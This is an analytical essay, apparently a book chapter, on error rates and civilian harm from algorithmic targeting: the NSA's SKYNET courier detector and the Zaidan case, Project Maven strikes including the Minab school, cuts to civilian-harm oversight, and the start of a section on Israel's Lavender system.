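The analysts had seven phones they believed belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. For each phone in turn, they trained the random forest to distinguish the other six from a random sample of 100,000 Pakistani phones, then checked how it scored the one they had left out. They assumed everyone in the random sample was harmless, which is nearly true when couriers are so rare.

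The NSA reported the false positive rate at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explained the choice to Grothoff and Porup (2016) for their article on the technology site Ars Technica, *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. He said that catching even one more courier would mean thousands more false positives.

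| Method | False positive rate when half the couriers are missed | Phones in the top 500 that the NSA was already monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 (expected) |
| Similarity to the average courier, all features | 20% | not given |
| Random forest, seven known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 21 |

The extra training phones came from NSA intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". The analysts kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns.

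If the NSA had applied these thresholds to all 55 million phones, a rate of 0.18% would have produced 99,000 false positives, and 0.008% would have produced 4,400. Grothoff and Porup give 15,000 for the lower rate, but they multiplied it by Pakistan's whole population, including people without phones. As in the earlier worked example, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how many real couriers there were, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew:

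| | Rate of 0.18% | Rate of 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless phones flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Share of flags that are wrong, if there were 100 couriers | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong, if there were 1,000 couriers | 99.5% | 90% |
| Couriers needed for half the flags to be right | 198,000 | 8,800 |

These totals assume that the NSA flagged every phone in the country that scored above the test threshold, but the slides do not show that it did. When the analysts ran the forest on all 55 million phones, they looked at the 500 highest scores. George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that the share of wrong flags would fall if the NSA scored only people within two steps of a known suspect, since a larger share of them would be real threats. The second deck suggests that analysts sometimes combined travel patterns with links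 to suspects.

The analysts took the fact that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500 phones as a sign that they were "on the right track". This is modest evidence, because the other 479 phones had no such confirmation and a phone that the NSA monitors need not belong to a courier. The expected figure of 0.64 monitored phones in a random 500 implies that the agency was already monitoring about 70,000 of the 55 million phones. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

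### Why seven couriers are too few

The threshold in the test depended on how the random forest scored seven phones. To miss about half of them, the analysts had to set it near the middle score. If the phone with that score had belonged to someone who travelled a little less, its score would have been lower, and many more harmless people might have scored above it. Even if the seven were a random sample of all couriers, a threshold set at the fourth-highest score could catch anywhere from 18% to 82% of all couriers (a 95% range). Nobody can therefore tell what the false positive rate would be at a threshold that catches half of all couriers.

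The seven were not a random sample either. Their users all served the same leadership, and the slides describe seven phones, so some could have had the same owner. Finding the seventh phone after studying the other six is much easier than finding a courier from another network. Ball's objection that the model would overlook any threat unlike the known ones applies here.

The 0.008% false positive rate was also based on only 8 false positives among the 100,000 phones. With so few, chance alone could put the true number nationwide anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700, before allowing for any problem with the couriers. The extra training phones did not improve every measure the analysts calculated. The mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when known couriers appear near the top of the list, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

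Ball's best-known criticism was that the NSA's assessment was "completely bullshit" if it had tested the model on the same records it used for training. A random forest can nearly memorise its training data, so such a test would not show how well it classifies new phones. The criticism seems wrong for the couriers' phones, because the analysts held each one out of training before testing the model on it, but it may be right for the harmless phones. The slides mention a single sample of 100,000 and do not make clear whether the analysts used the same phones to train the forest and to count its false positives. If they did, the forest would have flagged a far smaller share of those phones than of the other 54.9 million, because its training data had labelled them harmless.

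An earlier result in the same deck shows how much the comparison group matters. The analysts' first, simpler detector seemed to make errors 10% to 20% of the time, but it did "much worse" when they compared the couriers' phones with others that had also stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

### Ahmad Zaidan's score

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about him has a photograph, a watchlist number and three labels: member of al-Qaeda, member of the Muslim Brotherhood, and "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

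Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden more than once and received his taped messages for broadcast. Letters from bin Laden's compound indicate that al-Qaeda treated him as a journalist it was comfortable with. In one, bin Laden advised his deputies not to get involved in how Zaidan ran a planned documentary. In another, he worried that someone might be tracking journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", to find the people they met.

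Labelling Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda was a false positive unless the NSA had evidence beyond his travel patterns, which cannot show membership. The NSA has never produced such evidence. The writer Martin Robbins, replying to Grothoff and Porup, argued that the result was a success because the NSA had built a detector for people who carry messages to and from al-Qaeda, and Zaidan had done that. This is a fair defence of the algorithm as a way of finding leads, but a lead does not show that someone is a threat.

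Zaidan's label probably came from an earlier US government file rather than from SKYNET, since he already had a watchlist number. If so, he was wrongly listed before SKYNET scored him, and the score made the old entry look better founded. The analysts presented his high score as a finding, but they could equally have asked whether the detector and the watchlist contained the same error.

Peter Bergen, an American journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, told The Intercept that by this standard any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be a suspect. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) makes a similar point about local reporters, who routinely interview the Taliban and other militants. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan complained that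 nobody doubted Western reporters who met the same people. The slides give this complaint some support, because the harmless comparison group excluded phones linked to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The same problem probably affects people with no connection to the press. A lorry driver, a cloth trader or a vaccination worker may regularly travel between Peshawar and Lahore and stay overnight. Someone short of money may swap SIM cards for cheaper calls, receive calls without making any, and switch off the phone to save the battery. The slides don't break down errors by occupation, region or ethnic group, so nobody can say how often such people scored highly.

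### Did the scores lead to strikes?

In 2014 Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said that "we kill people based on metadata". Grothoff and Porup connected that remark to SKYNET and suggested that the algorithm may have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis as terrorists, possibly leading to their deaths. Near the end of their article, they wrote more cautiously that "what happens after that, we don't know".

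Robbins objected that the slides showed preliminary results from an experiment, not the output of a working system, and that nothing in them connected a score to a strike. He added that an agency looking for couriers wants to follow them, because killing a courier would lose the lead.

Robbins has the stronger case on the larger claim. Grothoff and Porup cite an estimate by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that US drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004. Even if all of them had been SKYNET false positives, they would have made up only about 4% of the 99,000. For the programme to have killed 2,000 innocent people, it would have to have caused at least half of all the deaths, a total that includes those from years before the slides. Grothoff and Porup suggest that development may have begun in 2007, because a date from that year appears on one of the decks.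 But that is the date of the NSA's classification manual, and it appears on many unrelated NSA documents.

However, Robbins went too far in concluding that nobody was dying because of the algorithm. He assumed that the NSA would always check a score against other intelligence. The second deck provides for human review, but it does not show what the reviewers looked at, how many phones they rejected, or what happened to the rest. A high score could have helped to put someone under surveillance, which could later have contributed to a strike. Hayden's remark suggests that this was possible, but it is not evidence that it happened.

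The documents show that by 2012 the NSA held bulk records of Pakistani calls, had scored about 55 million phones, and considered the results promising. They also show that it had labelled a well-known journalist a member of al-Qaeda. They do not show which threshold, if any, the agency used in operations, or whether a flag led to anyone's arrest or death. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results, and did not respond to Grothoff and Porup.

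A count of the dead would not show how many were false positives either, because nobody can learn that a victim was a reporter or a trader unless someone identifies him. The blog emptywheel argues that the US does too little to account for the unknown "military aged males" its drones kill.

### The lawsuit

In March 2017 Zaidan sued the US government in Washington together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who covered the rebels in Syria. Kareem had narrowly escaped five air attacks there in the summer of 2016. Both men believed they were on the "Kill List", the popular name for the list of people the US had approved for lethal attack, and wanted a chance to contest their inclusion. According to Courthouse News, they pointed out that the US offers no administrative process for doing so.

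A judge dismissed Zaidan's claims in June 2018 for lack of standing. Standing requires a plaintiff to show a real or imminent injury that the defendant caused. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the ruling (2018), the judge rejected the government's argument that Zaidan could not cite a leaked classified document. But the judge found that being named in an intelligence database did not imply being on the Kill List, and that Zaidan had not identified anyone with a high SKYNET score whom the US had attacked. Zaidan did not appeal.

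Kareem got further because he was a US citizen and had been near the explosions. The judge dismissed three of his claims, ruling that they would require a court to second-guess military decisions, but allowed three constitutional claims to proceed, including one that the government must hear him before trying to kill him. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. It argued that a person who learned he was a target could evade attack. In September 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted this argument in *Kareem v. Haspel* and dismissed the case. The judge had read classified statements in private to decide whether disclosure would be dangerous, not whether Kareem belonged on a list.

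According to a footnote to that ruling, the government had offered to read a written submission from Kareem in case it had decided to target him or was considering it. This was the nearest either man came to a remedy. Kareem refused and asked to see the government's information first, so that he could rebut it. The offer might have been worth accepting if the mistake was simple, though it is hard to correct a file without knowing what it contains.

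In January 2021 the appeals court set aside the state secrets ruling in *Kareem v. Haspel* and ordered the lower court to dismiss the suit for lack of standing instead (Henderson, 2021). Several air forces were bombing the areas where Kareem worked, the Syrian government was known to kill journalists, and Kareem's lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain that one of the missiles was of a type the US used. The decision is reasonable on those facts. The Syrian government and its allies were more likely to have carried out the attacks, and there is no evidence that SKYNET, which scanned phones in Pakistan, had anything to do with Kareem. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021 without giving a reason, as the legal charity Reprieve reported in *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021).

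The two rulings on standing still make it very hard for a wrongly listed person to get a hearing. He must offer plausible evidence that the US is targeting him, but the only conclusive evidence is secret. Surviving an attack isn't enough unless he can also show who launched it and whom they meant to hit.

### A villager with the same score

Zaidan had an employer that protested on his behalf, colleagues who vouched for him in the American press, and lawyers in Washington. None of this got the label withdrawn, but it put his denial on record alongside it. A farmer in North Waziristan with the same score would not have known about the score. The Intercept redacted the slides to protect the privacy of people named in them, so even after the leak most of those in the top 500 had no way to find out they were on the list.

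If the farmer had somehow found out, an American court would have dismissed his case as it dismissed Zaidan's. The claims that survived longest in Kareem's case depended on his American citizenship. Suing after a strike would not have helped much either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory sued for compensation after a US missile destroyed it, and the courts refused to judge a military decision. A Pakistani court could have heard the farmer's case but had no power to make the NSA open its files. US payments to civilians harmed by strikes, when families could get them, would have come too late to correct the score.

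He could have asked a local official or a tribal elder to vouch for him, but neither had any say over an American list. He could also have tried to look less suspicious by travelling less or leaving his phone off, but switching a phone off too often was one of the signs SKYNET used to flag people.

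## US strikes aided by Project Maven in Somalia, Syria and Iran

No public evidence connects a SKYNET score to a particular air strike, but a US official has publicly linked Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets with AI, to specific strikes. In February 2024 American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to find them. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, describes this in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) as the first such statement about individual strikes.

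By then Maven had been in use for six years. The Pentagon has never published the system's error rate in combat, so outsiders have to work from counts of civilian deaths, a few well-documented cases and leaks from one official review.

### From drone video to a list of targets

Maven has two main parts. The first is computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. People draw a box around each lorry, building or person in drone footage and label it. Developers train a neural network to reproduce these boxes and labels, and the network then searches new video for similar shapes. It gives each object it finds a position, a label and a score, and marks the object on the analyst's screen if the score is above a threshold. It can follow a car along a road by linking the boxes from one frame to the next.

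A label of this kind identifies an object, such as a pickup truck. It doesn't establish who owns the truck or what the driver intends, so an analyst or other software has to add that information. The label can therefore be correct even when the decision based on it is a false positive.

The second part is the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. It combines video, radar, satellite images and text on one screen and helps staff use them to identify targets (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner on the programme but left in 2018 after protests over its role. The platform now also includes Claude, a language model whose maker, Anthropic, has clashed with the Pentagon over limits on its military use.

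Maven's main attraction is speed. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who helped run the agency in charge of its computer vision, said that 20 people using the two parts together had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Airwars, he also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, reports that the first models' detection accuracy fell below 30% in new terrain and at times below 10%. These figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), an online summary of reporting on Maven. Snow, thick foliage and decoys also make detection less reliable. An accuracy of 30% could mean that the software found only 30% of the vehicles in the video, or that only 30% of the objects it marked as vehicles were vehicles. The second would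 be much more dangerous for a herder whose tent looked like a lorry.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that errors can build up when one tool feeds another. If five tools in a row are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 77% of the time. Human review between the steps can catch some errors.

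### The duty to verify a target

The laws of war require precautions against mistaken strikes, though not every mistaken strike is a crime. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If they are unsure whether an enemy is using a school or house for military purposes, they must presume that it is not. The US has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. That duty falls on the people who plan and order attacks, so commanders cannot pass it to Maven or its developer.

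How thoroughly an army can check its targets depends partly on how much time it has. If software cuts the work of preparing a target from hours to minutes, the army can use the saved time to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets. If it chooses to strike more, much of its shortage of time results from that choice.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

When the US military brought Maven to Somalia in December 2017, it had been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, with raids and drone strikes for more than a decade. Manson reports that the military installed Maven at Baledogle, an air base that housed American special forces. Somalia suited the developers, who had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile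 wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high".

A mistake had less serious consequences for the Americans in Somalia than in Iraq, presumably because fewer journalists were watching and Somalia's government had little power to object. But a Somali driver mistaken for a militant was in as much danger as an Iraqi one. In terms of Elkan's rule, the cost of a wrong flag was the same, but the deployer bore less of it. That makes a fragile state an attractive place to test a detector that still makes many mistakes.

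In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of what followed. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures, from which the ratios below follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
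|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19.

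The change in deadliness is also weaker evidence than it looks. One strike in seven is about 9 of the 64, and slightly more than one in five is about 32 of the 153. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes in Somalia changed just before the software arrived. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those conditions and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Each change would probably increase both the number of strikes and the number of civilians killed in each, even without AI.

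The timing suggests that the rules mattered more than Maven, at least at first. By Amnesty International's count, the US carried out 34 strikes in Somalia in the last nine months of 2017, more than in the five years from 2012 to 2016 combined. Nearly all of those strikes, which averaged 3.8 a month, came before Maven arrived. In 2018, Maven's first full year there, the US carried out 47 strikes, or 3.9 a month. The total rose to 63 in 2019, and Maven may have contributed to that increase. Shabibi points out that the programme was meant to find more targets faster.

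Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and concludes that nobody can establish AI's role without knowing which strikes used it. The Pentagon has classified any records it has of this. If it released them, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

The data are more useful as evidence against the opposite claim, that Maven made strikes more precise. Palantir told the two organisations that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". If so, the number of civilians killed per strike in Somalia should have fallen, other things being equal. It rose, but other factors also changed, so the rise does not disprove the claim. Palantir's statement includes no figures to support it.

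### Two official deaths

Counts of civilian deaths are only a rough guide to false positives. If a missile kills a militant and a farmer standing nearby, the farmer counts as a civilian death, though nobody mistook him for a threat. If analysts mistake a farmer for a militant and a strike kills him, the military may record him as a militant, so no official count of civilian deaths includes him.

This happened, at least for a year, after a strike near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. The Intercept (2019) reports that US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five terrorists and assessed that no civilians had died. Two of the dead were a mother and daughter, whom Pulitzer Center (2023) identifies as Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and Mariam Shilow Muse, four. They were on their way to visit Luul's brother and had got a lift with some men because they could not reach him by phone.

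By February 2020 these were still the only two civilian casualties that the command had accepted from hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars counted at least 79 deaths in two of those years. Amnesty International concluded in 2019 that five strikes it investigated in the Lower Shabelle region had killed 14 civilians. The command replied that none of its strikes had killed any civilians. Its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019, covering at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. The command has since confirmed a few more deaths.

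The command has video and intelligence that outsiders lack. Airwars relies heavily on local news and social media, so its figures may include strikes by other forces. Al-Shabaab also has an interest in describing its dead fighters as civilians. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The command at first classified a four-year-old as a terrorist, so its other assessments do not warrant much confidence.

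Africa Command stopped sharing information about casualties in 2025, as the number of strikes was reaching a record. Common Dreams reported that the antiwar journalist Dave DeCamp had counted 96 strikes so far that year, compared with 51 in Joe Biden's four years as president. The Guardian (2026) investigated explosions that hit the town of Jamaame on 15 November 2025 while a family was having breakfast. Dominican Republic Post's *The human cost of surging US air strikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that a suspected American strike left Maryam Haji Abdi Guled's son with shrapnel in his body. Nobody has publicly shown whether Maven played a part in either case.

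### The labourer's vehicle at Barisha

Maven's role is clearer in an attack in Syria in October 2019. US special forces were raiding a compound near the village of Barisha to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were giving a man named Barakat a lift home from his work at an olive press. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it. The ground commander then called in an attack.

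Helicopters fired on the vehicle and killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

As a test of computer vision, this detection would probably count as a success, because Maven found a vehicle that people had overlooked. The false positive was the judgement that the vehicle was a threat. The public accounts do not show whether Maven contributed to that judgement or only drew attention to the vehicle. Either way, the detection gave the commander a new decision to make during a raid, when overlooking a carload of fighters could have got Americans killed. A commander in that position has reason to treat a vehicle as a threat on very little evidence, and the people in it are harmed when that judgement is wrong.

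The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the result. Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, with Manson's book, so for more than six years Barakat could not have challenged the detection or asked what the software had shown the commander.

This is a single case, and it became public because the raid was famous. Nobody has published a list of cases in which Maven drew attention to a civilian in time to prevent an attack, if there were any.

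### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during classes. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), which used dozens of sources to identify the victims by name, counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Other estimates put the death toll above 175.

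The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from December 2025 showing people in front of the building. But a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school as part of the compound, and Central Command took the coordinates from that database.

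An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that this made no difference because the analyst recorded it in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry.

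The missiles hit the building the planners had chosen. The error was putting that building on the target list, so more accurate missiles could not have saved the children.

The US has changed its account of what happened. Trump at first said that Iran had done it, and by June was saying that "mistakes are made". By then the military had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base, but it had not formally admitted harming civilians. In September, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, which does not rule out that the planners believed the school was a military building. It judged that leaving the old entry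 uncorrected was worse than carelessness. The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its own review, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off on ordering an intelligence review that is standard in such cases. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings the same month, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's review had been almost finished for months, and that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

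### How much was AI to blame?

Most of what is known about the review's conclusions comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg for an investigation published in September 2026. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article openly hostile to the administration. The officials named four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The article's headline mentions only AI.

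The overreliance took two forms. First, US forces relied on Maven for speed. It condensed work that used to take hours into minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared some of the targets beforehand and many people worked in parallel, so nobody had to judge a building in 86 seconds. In Gaza, by contrast, an Israeli intelligence source described spending about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system had suggested. Second, some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on a target. Maven gave no such warning for Minab, and those staff may have taken this to mean that the intelligence had been checked.

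Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is reasonable for a platform that displays other people's data. It also means that Palantir and some of the deployer's staff had different ideas about whose job it was to spot a bad entry.

The entry had been wrong for almost a decade, and earlier reviewers had failed to correct it even though they were not fighting a war at the time. This is a strong argument for treating AI as a secondary cause. Lawfare, a website on law and security, argues that the real fault lies in a "deeply flawed decision-making process" for choosing targets. US doctrine includes an optional check on the accuracy of intelligence, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether Central Command did this for Minab. Jack Shanahan,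 a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), also treats the outdated data as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

However, a wrong database entry kills people only if someone acts on it. Without Maven, Central Command might have struck fewer sites on the first day and spent longer on each. Someone looking at a recent commercial satellite image could probably have recognised the site as a school within a few minutes. It is impossible to know whether anyone would have looked, but the faster pace made it less likely. On the evidence so far, the error came from the database and the people responsible for it, and the speed of AI-assisted planning removed one of the last opportunities to catch it.

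Nobody knows how many similar errors there were. The US had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, and Hudson, a commentator on foreign policy, writes that Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 strikes in the war. An error rate of 1% would mean that 130 of the 13,000 targets were invalid. Minab drew worldwide attention because so many children died there and satellite images showed the school plainly. Western newspapers might never report a mistaken strike on a warehouse with two night watchmen inside.

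### The dismantling of the civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence might have caught the error. Established in 2023, it trained commands to avoid civilian casualties and to investigate the ones they caused. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The center also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Two defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

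The cuts went beyond this office. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon reduced its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike.

It is hard to say how much difference the staff would have made. The centre had only just become fully operational when the cuts began, and Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Turse that it had "minimal time to show value". Ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets in detail in a day, but they could have searched the list in advance for schools and hospitals near military sites, such as the school in Minab, which shared a wall with one.

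Their loss also affects what the military learns after a strike. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools are improving.

The Pentagon still reports civilian casualties to Congress every year. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) describes the report on 2025, which the Pentagon had not released to the public. The report counted 153 civilians killed in that spring's American campaign in Yemen, while the Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238. Another 15 attacks were still under review. The Pentagon's figure is about two-thirds of the independent one, a much smaller gap than in Somalia, although an official who spoke to Turse called the Pentagon's figure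 a lowball number.

Even a thorough assessment of civilian deaths may reveal little about AI. Airwars reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments and found that they examine whether civilians died, not what technology selected the target. When Airwars investigated the February 2024 strikes, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used" in the attack in question, then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether it was among those its technology chief had described. If the military doesn't record which strikes used Maven, it can't calculate Maven's error rate, even for internal use.

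### Can AI reduce civilian casualties?

Lewis has long argued that AI can help prevent civilian harm. He founded the centre for AI at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that advises the US military. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) examines thousands of past incidents in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Somalia to identify how each led to civilian harm and at which points software could have prevented it.

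One such mechanism is misassociation, in which someone attaches correct information to the wrong place. In an example from the paper, a pilot matched a threat report to the location of civilians and friendly forces, and attacked them. Software that compared the coordinates in the report with those in the weapon could have raised an alarm. A similar program could detect people entering the target area after the last check, or compare a target list with public maps. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and referring any discrepancy to a human.

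These tools are also detectors, but they look for signs of civilians, so the consequences of the two errors are reversed. A false alarm about a school makes the army lose a few minutes or give up a target, but if the tool misses a school, children may die. Elkan's rule then calls for a low threshold, which leaves the deployer to bear the consequences of the false alarms, and a deployer in a hurry may not want to. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces seldom request such features, and so developers do not supply them.

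The changes Palantir and Central Command made after Minab support Lewis on both points. Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence on a target for inconsistencies and facts that would disqualify the target. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. If Palantir could add the function within months, it could probably have supplied it before the war had the military asked.

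It is unclear whether the new checks work. A program that only rereads the old database will miss an entry that is outdated but consistent. To catch it, the program needs a second source, such as recent imagery or the tool in which the analyst left the note in 2019. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* also quotes sceptics who say that technology cannot replace professional judgement. Automatic checks might also encourage staff to look less carefully themselves, as some seem to have done when they assumed that Maven would spot old intelligence.

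Hudson suggests borrowing a rule from software engineering called an error budget, under which engineers stop releasing new versions when failures exceed an agreed level and resume only once they understand the problem. By contrast, while the Minab investigation was still open, the Pentagon moved to make the Maven Smart System a permanent programme with secure funding, for use across the armed forces.

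### Claims and condolence payments

Civilians harmed by American forces abroad can in principle obtain money in two ways. The Foreign Claims Act covers accidents such as a collision with an army lorry, but it excludes harm from combat. For combat harm, the military can offer a condolence (or ex gratia) payment, which admits no fault and which nobody has a right to receive. A 2019 law authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments worldwide, on conditions that included a commander's finding that the recipient was friendly to the United States. If a full year's allowance were divided among the families of the 156 people killed in Minab, it would come to about $19,000 for each death.

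In practice, a family first has to persuade the military that it killed or injured a civilian. Barakat failed to do this, even though an American broadcaster was investigating the case. Most Somali families are in a weaker position, since many live in areas al-Shabaab controls and have no American office they can safely visit. The families in Minab cannot expect a payment from a government that has not formally accepted responsibility and is at war with their own.

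Even when the military admits killing a civilian, the family may not be paid. In the February 2024 strikes, a missile hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. It is unclear whether the car was a valid target, so his death may have been collateral damage rather than a false positive. The military later admitted that it had killed a civilian, and Airwars believes this may be the first time any armed force has admitted doing so in a strike that used AI. Almost a year after the attack, the family received a letter of condolence signed by the chief of staff of the US Air Force, but it did not explain what had gone wrong.

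Al-Rawi's brother Anmar, who had to identify the remains, said the family received no money from the US. Central Command declined to comment. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered the family 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairing their house.

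## Lists of suspected fighters in Gaza: the Lavender system

Israeli intelligence officers have said that a system called Lavender rated most people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that about one in ten of the people it marked for attack was not a militant. The Israeli military denies using a system of this kind. The Pentagon has never given an error rate for Project Maven in combat.

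Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published in April 2024 by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six officers spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. All of them had served in the war and had used AI to find targets.

### From dozens of targets to tens of thousands

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. In earlier wars, senior commanders were the only fighters the Israeli army had bombed in their homes. Before each such attack, an officer had to confirm the man's rank and find out where he lived and when he was home. Intelligence staff could do this because the list had only a few dozen names.

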